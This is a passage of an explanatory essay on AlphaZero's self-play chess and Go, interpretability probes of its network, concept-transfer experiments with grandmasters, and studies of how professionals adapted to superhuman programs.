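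DeepMind next generalized AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero and trained separate copies of it for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The chess version trained for nine hours on 44 million games, with draws scored as 0. It played Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. At the time, Stockfish judged positions by adding up hundreds of weighted features that people had chosen.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of its first 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* page notes that the playing conditions drew criticism and that AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for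 positions it had already analysed, very little for a program running on 64 threads.

DeepMind then arranged a 1,000-game match under better conditions, with Stockfish given 32 gigabytes of memory, tables of solved endgames and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. Counting draws as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57 percent, down from 64 percent in the first match but still a clear lead. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

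Stockfish cannot run on the chips that AlphaZero needs, so the programs could not use the same hardware. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, so hardware is unlikely to explain the result.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. These figures don't measure how much arithmetic each program did, since each use of AlphaZero's large network takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's quick evaluations. But the number of positions matters more for the question of relevance. AlphaZero won while examining about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, so it must have been good at choosing which ones to examine. It was still far less selective than the human players Dreyfus described, who consider 100 or 200 alternatives in a whole turn.

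*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), which a grandmaster and a Women's International Master wrote with DeepMind's help, gives an example of this selection. In one position from a win over Stockfish, AlphaZero's network put 75 percent of its probability on four moves before any search. The pawn advance that AlphaZero played was fourth, with 10 percent. After only 64 steps of search, AlphaZero's expected score was 87 percent for this move and 60 percent for the move initially ranked first. Unlike at move 37, the network itself had proposed the right move, although it took the search to rank it first.

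### Activity before material

Chess players were most interested in how AlphaZero won. In *AlphaZero* (2018), an article on DeepMind's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues say that the program seemed to value material less than usual and would sacrifice it early for much later gains. Sadler and Regan found the same habit. They also found that AlphaZero tried to keep its own pieces active and its opponent's passive, and that it often marched a rook's pawn, one of the two pawns on the outer edges of the board, up to the enemy king.

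Sadler and Regan call one game from the 2017 match "Risky rooks", and it shows all these habits. AlphaZero, playing White, let Stockfish take a central pawn on move 8 and developed its own pieces faster in return. People had already played this sacrifice. Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, a chess column in The Spectator, marks Black's 15th move as the first new one in the game.

AlphaZero did not try to win the pawn back right away. By move 22 it had a rook deep in Black's half of the board, close to the king. It began advancing its rook's pawn on move 31, and by move 42 the pawn had reached the sixth row, directly in front of the pawns protecting Black's king. Stockfish won a second pawn on move 44 and a move later retreated its queen to the corner beside the king. Sadler's engines chose the same retreat after six hours of analysis.

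AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, and on move 49 placed its other rook on the diagonal that was the Black queen's only way out. The Black queen could now either capture this rook, which White's queen protected, or move to a square where a White pawn could take it. On the usual scale, AlphaZero was four points behind in material, but that count included nine points for a Black queen that could do nothing. Stockfish gave up the queen for the rook on move 56 and resigned four moves later.

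A program that adds up fixed values has difficulty with such a position. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that traditional engines count the mobility of pieces but treat it the same way in almost every position, so they have to give it a low weight to limit the damage where it is unimportant. A neural network can learn in which positions mobility matters and give it much more weight there. This is relevance in the sense used in the frame problem, since the same fact can be decisive in one position and negligible in another.

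In another game, AlphaZero gave away an advanced pawn that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. This gained it time to push its pawns on the other side of the board, which shut White's king in near the corner. The plan took Sadler completely by surprise.

Some of AlphaZero's ideas had appeared in earlier human games. Sadler and Regan compare "Risky rooks" with a game from 2000 in which Judit Polgar used her queen to shut in her opponent's king and rook. They also reprint a 2007 game in which the teenage Magnus Carlsen advanced his rook's pawn much as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero used such ideas more often, and in positions where experts would not have expected them. *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) describes a game in which it pushed a rook's pawn to cramp the enemy king even after the queens had left the board. AlphaZero also rediscovered the common human openings, but as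 training went on it often dropped known variations because, Lai said, it found ways to refute them.

DeepMind at first published only ten games, all AlphaZero wins, which were a poor basis for judging its style. The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)* reports that Sadler and Regan studied more than two thousand unpublished games, so their conclusions have much better evidence behind them. Nielsen, who works with Carlsen, cautions that with Black, AlphaZero favoured the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess. It played aggressively when that seemed the best way to score, and quietly otherwise.

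Kasparov was pleased to see AlphaZero play in a style like his own. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, a *Science* editorial, Kasparov (2018) argued that most programs reflect the prejudices of their programmers, whereas AlphaZero programs itself, so "its style reflects the truth". The contrast with other programs is fair, since nobody programmed AlphaZero to favor active play, but the claim about truth is too strong. AlphaZero's style reflects what won games against earlier versions of itself under a particular kind of search, and it still lost six games to Stockfish. Kasparov also expected such systems to miss exceptions to what they had learned, even in chess.

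### What people still supplied

Both papers list the knowledge that the programs received. Together with the basic design, it came to this:

- The rules, including the legal moves in every position, the result of each move and when the game ends.
- A way of scoring finished games, and the reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with 0 for a draw in chess and shogi.
- The geometry of the board, which the network received as a grid. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board.
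- The tree search, the type of network and the training method.
- Practical settings, such as a maximum length for games and an amount of noise suited to the usual number of legal moves.

The list contains no advice about good moves. AlphaGo Zero was even allowed to fill in the empty points that kept its own groups alive, which is usually a terrible move and one that all earlier Go programs had ruled out.

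The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks this is still a good deal of built-in knowledge. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he objects to DeepMind's claim that its programs learned from a blank slate. He treats cognition as depending on experience and on built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing the world. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. But AlphaGo Zero did not learn its tree search, which people who knew Go well had designed.

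Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which learned from the screen, the score and the available joystick moves. The Atari system was not given the rules, and it had no tree search and no representation designed for a particular game. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, and he concludes that AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because DeepMind had built in the right things. He had no test of the Atari system on Go, but his conclusion is plausible because tree search was central to AlphaGo Zero.

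AlphaZero's results show that some of the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero saved training but was not essential. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data from each position, yet it won 61 percent of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It also used the same type of network for chess, which suits that network less well because its layers combine neighbouring squares, while a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

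This reply does not show that AlphaZero was a blank slate, since it kept the search and the rules. Its design also contains assumptions about relevance. One, built into the layers that combine neighbouring points, is that nearby stones are more likely to affect each other. Another, built into the tree search, is that a move is important because of what can follow from it. But these assumptions are very general, and do not include specific knowledge such as that corners are worth taking first or that a trapped queen is worth less than a free one. Marcus is right about the blank slate, but the built-in structure he describes is not human precedent in the sense of recorded examples, and it could not have specified which sacrifices AlphaZero should make.

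The reward is a different matter, because everything the programs learned about good moves depended on this given goal.

### Self-play engines in 2026

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but other programmers rebuilt its method from the papers. The best-known result in chess is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that Sadler and Regan described in 2018 as a dangerous challenger to the leading engines. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020 and dropped its handcrafted evaluation entirely in 2023, while keeping its very fast search. Its developers have trained that network largely on data from Leela's games, so Stockfish's evaluation of positions now also comes largely from self-play.

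KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, also learns by self-play. Its developer, David Wu, put back some of the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had left out, including an input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder. This made training take much less computation, which supports Marcus's view that built-in knowledge is useful. Both KataGo and Leela can reach superhuman strength without human games.

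## Looking inside AlphaZero for ideas humans lacked

AlphaZero's network could rank good moves highly before any search. It may have relied on general ideas about chess, such as the danger of an exposed king, or on a huge number of separate learned responses, each tied to positions much like those in its training games. Its moves are consistent with either explanation. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere therefore examined the network's internal activity, first for ideas chess players already had and then for ideas they lacked.

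### How a probe works

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position through 20 layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into 16,384 numbers called activations. Nobody decided in advance what these numbers should mean. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether human concepts could be read from them.

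For this test, a concept had to be something a computer could calculate for any position. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, and others were scores, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The team took many of the scores from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8 and programmed another 116 concepts themselves.

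A probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Each z is an activation, each w is an adjustable weight, and b is a constant. The team left the network unchanged and fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They measured the probe's accuracy on 30,000 other positions. For concepts that are scores, they used r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

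The formula has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the concept from where the pieces are. As a check, the team tried to read each concept from the raw board position and from a network with random weights. If a formula did badly on both but well on the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read.

### Material first, then king safety

Training ran for a million steps. Probes detected many concepts poorly until about step 32,000, then improved quickly. From step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75.

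McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. When they gave it only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, with a queen worth about nine pawns. AlphaZero had arrived at these values without being given any. This is consistent with its many sacrifices, because the values are averages over many positions and AlphaZero departed from them in particular ones.

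In a test with a wider set of concepts, material and space began to predict AlphaZero's estimates after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Kramnik had reached a similar account before he saw any of these results, by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which in his view evaluated material only crudely. The version from step 64,000 won 79 games against the one from step 32,000 and lost one, mainly because it evaluated king safety better.

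The network had also learned to look slightly ahead. Probes could detect in it whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with greater accuracy in later layers. In the 12 positions where a probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, but AlphaZero's network apparently took them into account. Dreyfus's distinction between zeroing in and counting out is therefore less sharp in AlphaZero than it sounds, since some short calculation happens inside the network that proposes the moves.

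A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. The longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), explains that a probe for one concept may instead be detecting another that usually accompanies it. Researchers could test for this by altering the activations and watching what changes, but the alteration might put the network into a state that never occurs in play. The probes could barely detect some concepts, especially ones about pawns. AlphaZero may not have represented these concepts, or it may have spread them over more activations than a probe with few non-zero weights can combine.

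### Different routes through the openings

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded chess. They used entropy, in bits, to measure how evenly a player's choices are spread over White's 20 possible first moves. Entropy is zero if the player always makes the same move and log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if the player chooses all 20 equally often.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent to an even choice among |
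|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 moves |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 moves |
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 moves |
| AlphaZero, end of training | 2.86 bits | 7.3 moves |

Early human players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives, whereas AlphaZero began with every opening move and discarded most of them. Part of this contrast arises because AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, while the human record for 1400 to 1800 consists of 135 games, mostly by fairly expert players. Random noise in AlphaZero's training games also kept some probability on every move, so the figure for the end of training overstates how varied its preferences were.

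AlphaZero found the popular human openings in a short period between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, soon after it had learned what the pieces are worth. At the start, it gave the four most common replies to the king's pawn opening a combined probability of 20 percent, the same as if it were choosing evenly among 20 moves. By step 60,000, their combined probability had risen to 80 percent.

But a network's strong preference for a move is not always evidence that the move is better, because separate training runs did not always favor the same move. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the main openings, Black can choose the Berlin Defence or a small pawn move that many experts now consider equally good. Two runs of AlphaZero gave the Berlin about 90 percent of the probability, and two others gave the pawn move nearly as much. AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin, which Nielsen pointed out, may therefore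 be an accident of one training run.

### Human ideas without human games

AlphaZero learned many concepts that people also have, and it cannot have taken them from human games. The most likely explanation is that material, mobility and a safe king affect who wins, and a similar explanation fits the joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered. So a machine that gives weight to the same things people do has not necessarily copied them.

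A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined, so the probe results are evidence that the network had some general ideas, but not that it had any new ones. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns, which doesn't require defining concepts in advance. One pattern in the third layer corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

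### Finding a concept nobody has named

Several members of the same team then looked in AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) represent an idea as a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations. They measure how strongly a position shows the idea by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the vector and adding up the results.

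The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had probably learned something about these positions late in its training. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and lines it had rejected. They looked for a vector that scored the preferred line higher than the rejected ones at every step and had as few non-zero numbers as possible.

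Suppose a layer had three activations instead of thousands. At one step, the preferred line produces 2, 1 and 4, and a rejected line produces 2, 3 and 1. The vector (0, 0, 1) counts only the third activation, so it passes because the preferred line scores 4 and the rejected line scores 1. The vector (0, −1, 0) also passes, with scores of −1 and −3. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected lines at many steps eliminates most of these candidates. Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the preferred line must score lower instead.

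The method assumes that ideas correspond to directions in the activations. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though it has worked well in many other networks. If it fails for some ideas, the search will miss them, but the vectors it does find can still be meaningful. A vector can fit the lines of play from one position without representing anything general, so the team needed ways to identify the useful ones.

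### Useful to another program, and absent from human games

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero's network could learn from it. Before training, this student network chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

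The students that trained on a concept's positions improved much faster on new examples of it. Fifty passes through a small set of positions brought them to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training to reach. But they also did better on random positions than the students that had trained on random positions. The examples may have improved their chess in general, so the gains do not show that each vector captured one specific idea.

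The team looked for novelty by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them all. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269, and those from the grandmasters' games had a rank of 7,857. The ranks of the bare board positions were almost equal, at 728 and 730, so a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the difference.

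A 5 percent difference in rank is weak evidence of new ideas. Rank counts every direction along which the positions vary, even slightly. A network trained on its own games may also represent those games in finer detail, whether or not they contain anything people don't know.

The team used a more specific test to score each concept. They tried to rebuild its vector by combining the main directions found in human games, then did the same with an equal number of directions from AlphaZero's games:

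novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

If a concept's vector points partly in a direction along which human games never vary, no combination of directions from human games can rebuild it exactly. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions used, which removed another 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Because this test measures only what appears in human games, people may already know some of the concepts that pass it. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely reach a position where they can use it, or they may avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

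### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players, all current or former holders of a world title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had helped write the earlier study of AlphaZero, so he already knew its play well.

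Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. The experiment had three phases:

1. The players solved four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. They studied the same puzzles again, together with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, counting those that appeared twice. Chance decided which puzzles went into the first and third phases, and nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, adds that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. It also gives the scores as percentages:

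| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The journal version lists the fourth player's later score as 7 of 15, or 47 percent, but the 6-point gain it reports fits 7 of 16.

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the smallest standard error consistent with these counts is about 0.32. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker. The team describes the experiment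 as only a proof of concept.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The team compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when the students were programs, but not when they were grandmasters. The grandmasters may simply have learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers and become more willing to reject the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. That may reduce the effect, but we can't tell by how much without a control group.

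Scoring answers by AlphaZero's choice also means the experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero, not playing strength. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so its move is probably good in most of the puzzles. But where two moves are about equally good, a player could lose a point for choosing the other one. For example, a player who chose the Berlin Defence would have lost the point if scored against half of the training runs.

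### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the puzzles comes from the opening, with White about to make move 9. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

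This difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves the other knight, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up nine points of material for seven and has no immediate attack that wins it back, but continues to develop pieces. White is better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6. The same sacrifice would leave White lost if the pawn were on h7.

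In many positions, whether a pawn is on h6 or h7 hardly matters, but AlphaZero chose a move whose only purpose was to change which of those squares the pawn was on. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of the four new ones afterwards.

No single element of the line is new. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness in front of the king, and they have sacrificed queens for centuries. The concept is also hard to define. In another puzzle for the same vector, White quietly repositions the queen to prepare a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. A commenter on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* could not find a common theme between the two positions, and the blogger answered that the concept was a mixture of simpler ones. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element is not obvious. They linked the vector to the known concepts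 of space and recapturing, which narrows it down only slightly. The vector may represent an idea for which people have no word, or it may group positions that have little in common.

### New concept or deeper calculation

The blogger doubts that the grandmasters lacked any concept. Players often know an idea and notice it, but reject it because they miss a critical move. They may also see several good ideas and struggle to weigh them. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. A grandmaster would easily think of provoking the pawn, but would see little reason to do so without seeing, several moves ahead, that the queen sacrifice works.

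The results with the student programs count against this explanation, at least for machines. Those students learned to find the final network's move in positions they had not seen, and they did so without any search, so the examples had not taught them to calculate further during a game. The grandmasters' improvement also counts against it, since a few dozen puzzles can hardly have made a world-class player calculate more deeply. But the grandmasters may have learned only to apply their calculation to stranger moves. Comparing them with a second group that studied equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles with no shared concept would help to distinguish between these explanations.

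Schut and colleagues suggest a different explanation for what the players were missing. They write that people develop "prior biases over which concepts may be relevant" in a given position, while AlphaZero formed its own connections between positions and concepts. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. Every player knows how to regroup, but the exposed king makes regrouping seem irrelevant.

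On this account, the grandmasters had the necessary ideas but misjudged when they were relevant. This would explain why AlphaZero's moves looked unnatural to them even though they could understand the plans afterwards. Schut and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. They also suggest that the difference may arise because people play against opponents who get tired and run short of time, so a plan that is second best in theory may be the better choice in practice.

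If the conjecture is right, human precedent can hide what is relevant as well as reveal it. Players learn from expert games which ideas usually apply in which positions, so they don't have to consider everything. But this also makes them less likely to consider an idea in the unusual position where it is the best one. AlphaZero had habits too, as its conflicting preferences in the Ruy Lopez show, but it formed them without human expert games.

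## What human players adopted from the machines

In a DeepMind experiment, four grandmasters worked through a few dozen puzzles based on AlphaZero's ideas. Chess and Go professionals have studied strong programs for years, and databases hold nearly all their games. Those games show which of the programs' ways of playing people adopted, and give some evidence of whether people play better as a result.

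### The early 3-3 invasion

The best-known change in Go is in the corners. Players often open with a stone on a 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from two edges cross. The opponent can invade underneath it, on the 3-3 point, and make a small living group in the corner. In exchange, the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Professionals had long played this invasion, but usually later in the game, and teachers thought the wall was worth far more than the corner while the board was nearly empty.

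AlphaGo Master invaded at 3-3 very early in some of the online games it played around New Year 2017, and professionals soon did the same. The sequence had traditionally ended with an exchange that tidied up the invader's stones but made the opponent's wall solid. The program left out this exchange, so the wall kept some weaknesses, and giving the opponent that wall was less of a disadvantage than people had assumed.

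*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much corner play changed overall. The researchers recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They compared games before and after February 2017, when an update gave Leela, a publicly available Go program, a learning method like AlphaGo's.

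The five sequences that had been most common quickly went out of use. Four of the five that replaced them had been rare. One sequence that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7 percent of the total. That figure counts only one exact order of eight moves, not all 3-3 invasions.

| | Before February 2017 | Peak afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common new sequence | About 0% | 18.7% |
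| Combined share of the four most common sequences | 8–13% | 37% |
| Concentration index | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Equivalent number of equally common sequences | 200 | 20 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all corner sequences. If players used 200 sequences equally often, each would have a share of 0.005, and the index would also be 0.005. By this measure, professionals went from using the equivalent of 200 corner sequences to 20 within a few years.

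Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. But the shares had been stable for about 15 years, and it is hard to think of anything else that could have changed them so suddenly. They report that the new sequences are fairer to both sides than the old ones. They used a Go program to judge this, so the result is stronger evidence that players now agree with the programs than that the old joseki were bad.

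The strongest players changed the most. The ten most common sequences of 2021 made up 66.8 percent of those started by the top tenth of players that year, and 52.6 percent of those started by the bottom tenth. In 2003 the same ten made up about 4 percent and 2.5 percent, respectively. Choi and colleagues conclude that players now put a program's evaluation ahead of their own preferences, at least early in the game. But each sequence covers only eight moves in one corner, in a game of 200 moves or more, and players may still show their own style in the rest.

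### Rook's pawns and slow pressure

In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, the Canadian FIDE Master Doknjas (2022) names the advance of the rook's pawn as perhaps the most popular chess idea from the new engines. Either side pushes its h-pawn up the board to take squares away from the enemy king. White uses this advance, for example, against the Grünfeld Defence, in which Black places a bishop on g7, a square that White's pawn attacks once it reaches h6. A sharp line against the Grünfeld that uses the advance became much more popular from 2019, when top players were widely using neural-network engines. Doknjas gives no frequencies, and the timing is the main evidence that the engines were responsible.

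Players also came to trust slow pressure more. Doknjas discusses a game in which Alexander Grischuk, playing White against Hikaru Nakamura, entered a position that older engines rated as satisfactory for Black. Newer engines rated it much worse for Black, because White could keep improving his position for a long time while Black had no easy way to free himself. Grischuk agreed with the newer assessment.

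According to Doknjas, Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, named AlphaZero as an inspiration for his outstanding results in 2019. Yet Carlsen had already played such an advance in 2007, and Doknjas stresses that the idea is not new. The engines led Carlsen and others to judge the advance worth playing more often. This fits Schut and colleagues' conjecture that the grandmasters in their study already had most of the ideas but misjudged when they were relevant.

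### Did the players get better?

Players may copy a stronger opponent out of fashion, so a change in habits does not show that they improved. To measure improvement, several teams had a superhuman program grade human moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call their measure the human–AI gap:

gap = winning chance after the program's move − winning chance after the player's move

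The program estimates the player's chance of winning after its own choice of move and after the player's. If these are 55 percent and 52 percent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap is zero if the player chooses the program's move.

Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's method, to grade 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap was about 3.5 points. They also tried the measure on a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using a program during an online match in 2020. Over her first 50 moves in that game, her average gap was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games. The measure therefore picks up help from a program, but it would do so even if it recorded only agreement with programs and not good play. Winners also had smaller gaps than losers, which is better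 evidence that the measure reflects good play.

The gap between human and machine play hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It began to narrow clearly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used South Korea's compulsory military service to test whether the program was the cause. Players serving in the army had little chance to use it and did not improve over those months, while the other players did. But soldiers could also enter at most one tournament a month, so a lack of practice may have held them back too.

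Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning as well as its moves. Players had only game records from AlphaGo, whereas Leela Zero displayed candidate moves, each with a winning chance and an expected continuation. This is plausible, but players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position, including every mistake in their own games. That on-demand analysis may have helped them more than seeing the program's reasoning.

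Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points, or 30 percent, smaller. Errors of ten points or more became a third less common, and players more often chose the move the program rated best. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, had no such effect. This suggests that players gained from the new programs' better judgement, not merely from having another opponent to practise against.

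Choi and colleagues describe the Leela of February 2017 as far stronger than any professional, which is doubtful. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, puts a version still in wide use around the end of that year at the level of the best Europeans, who are weaker than the best Asian professionals. The exact date makes little difference to the result. Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain was only about 0.2 points at first and grew by roughly 0.12 points every quarter, so most of it came after Leela Zero appeared.

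Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals improved more than stronger ones because they had more mistakes to get rid of. This is compatible with the study of corner sequences, in which the strongest players changed most, because that study measured how much players replaced their openings, not how much they improved.

Chess shows a similar rise. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of play improved substantially twice in the past four decades, first in the late 1990s with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s with neural-network engines. Younger players gained more from the first and adults more from the second, the reverse of the age pattern in Go.

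The second rise is more interesting for the question of relevance because chess players had already had engines stronger than any human for years. If engines helped only by pointing out blunders, the older ones should have been enough. The improvement is consistent with players having learned from the new engines, which weighed the features of a position differently. But the new engines were also stronger, and the timing of the rise doesn't establish which ideas caused it.

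### Memory or understanding

A player can reproduce a program's opening moves without knowing why they are good. Memory is enough as long as the opponent follows the same sequence. Whether the player understands the moves should become clear when the opponent departs from that sequence or when the nearby stones are different.

In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths tried to distinguish the two using the first 60 moves of more than 100,000 professional games from 1950 to 2021. Besides the quality of moves, they measured novelty, which they defined as 60 minus the number of the move at which a game first differed from every earlier game in the database. A game that became new at move 15 would score 45. Both quality and novelty rose after superhuman programs appeared, and novel moves tended to be better.

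The researchers reasoned that if players had only memorised a program's moves, the improvement should vanish once a game became new or a player departed from the program's first choice, and should fade towards move 60. None of this happened, so they rejected memorisation and concluded that the programs had led people to explore.

The Go teacher who wrote the essay on disempowerment, tuesdaybornwhale, disputes this conclusion in a blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. The teacher argues that the tests suit chess, where players memorise whole positions, but not Go, where they memorise one corner at a time. Because the corners barely affect each other early in a game, both players may still be playing from memory in every corner at move 21, when 99 percent of whole-board positions are new. In one of the teacher's own games, the position was new from move 7, but both players had made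 only memorised moves by move 36. Departing from the program's first choice also proves little, because the program often rates more than ten early moves as nearly equal, and players know many of them.

The figures on corner sequences support this objection. If professionals used only 20 sequences, all equally often, four corners could combine in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 ways, which is more than the number of games in many databases. Most games would soon reach a new whole-board position even if both players knew every corner by heart. A newly popular corner sequence also makes positions count as novel simply because older games do not contain it. Novelty can therefore rise while players use fewer and fewer sequences, as they did after 2017.

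tuesdaybornwhale goes further and concludes that people have hardly improved at all where it counts. Strong players make only five to ten real decisions before move 60, on this account, and the earlier work by Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement after it. But that work counted each player's own moves. The 2021 paper by Shin and colleagues reports smaller gaps over each player's first 50 moves, which means up to about move 100 on the board, in games that averaged 216 moves. There was no visible change from there on. Between moves 60 and 100 the groups of stones run into each other, and memorised corner sequences can no longer settle what to play. Part of the improvement in that stretch probably has another source.

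The study of move quality by Choi and colleagues also suggests a small gain beyond the opening. Over the first 30 moves, younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players did. Over the first 180 moves, the difference was 0.050. The second figure includes the first 30 moves, and taking them out leaves:

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02 points per move

This is about a tenth of the difference in the opening. The calculation is rough because it treats every game as lasting at least 180 moves. It also covers only the difference between two age groups, so it would miss any improvement older players made later in the game.

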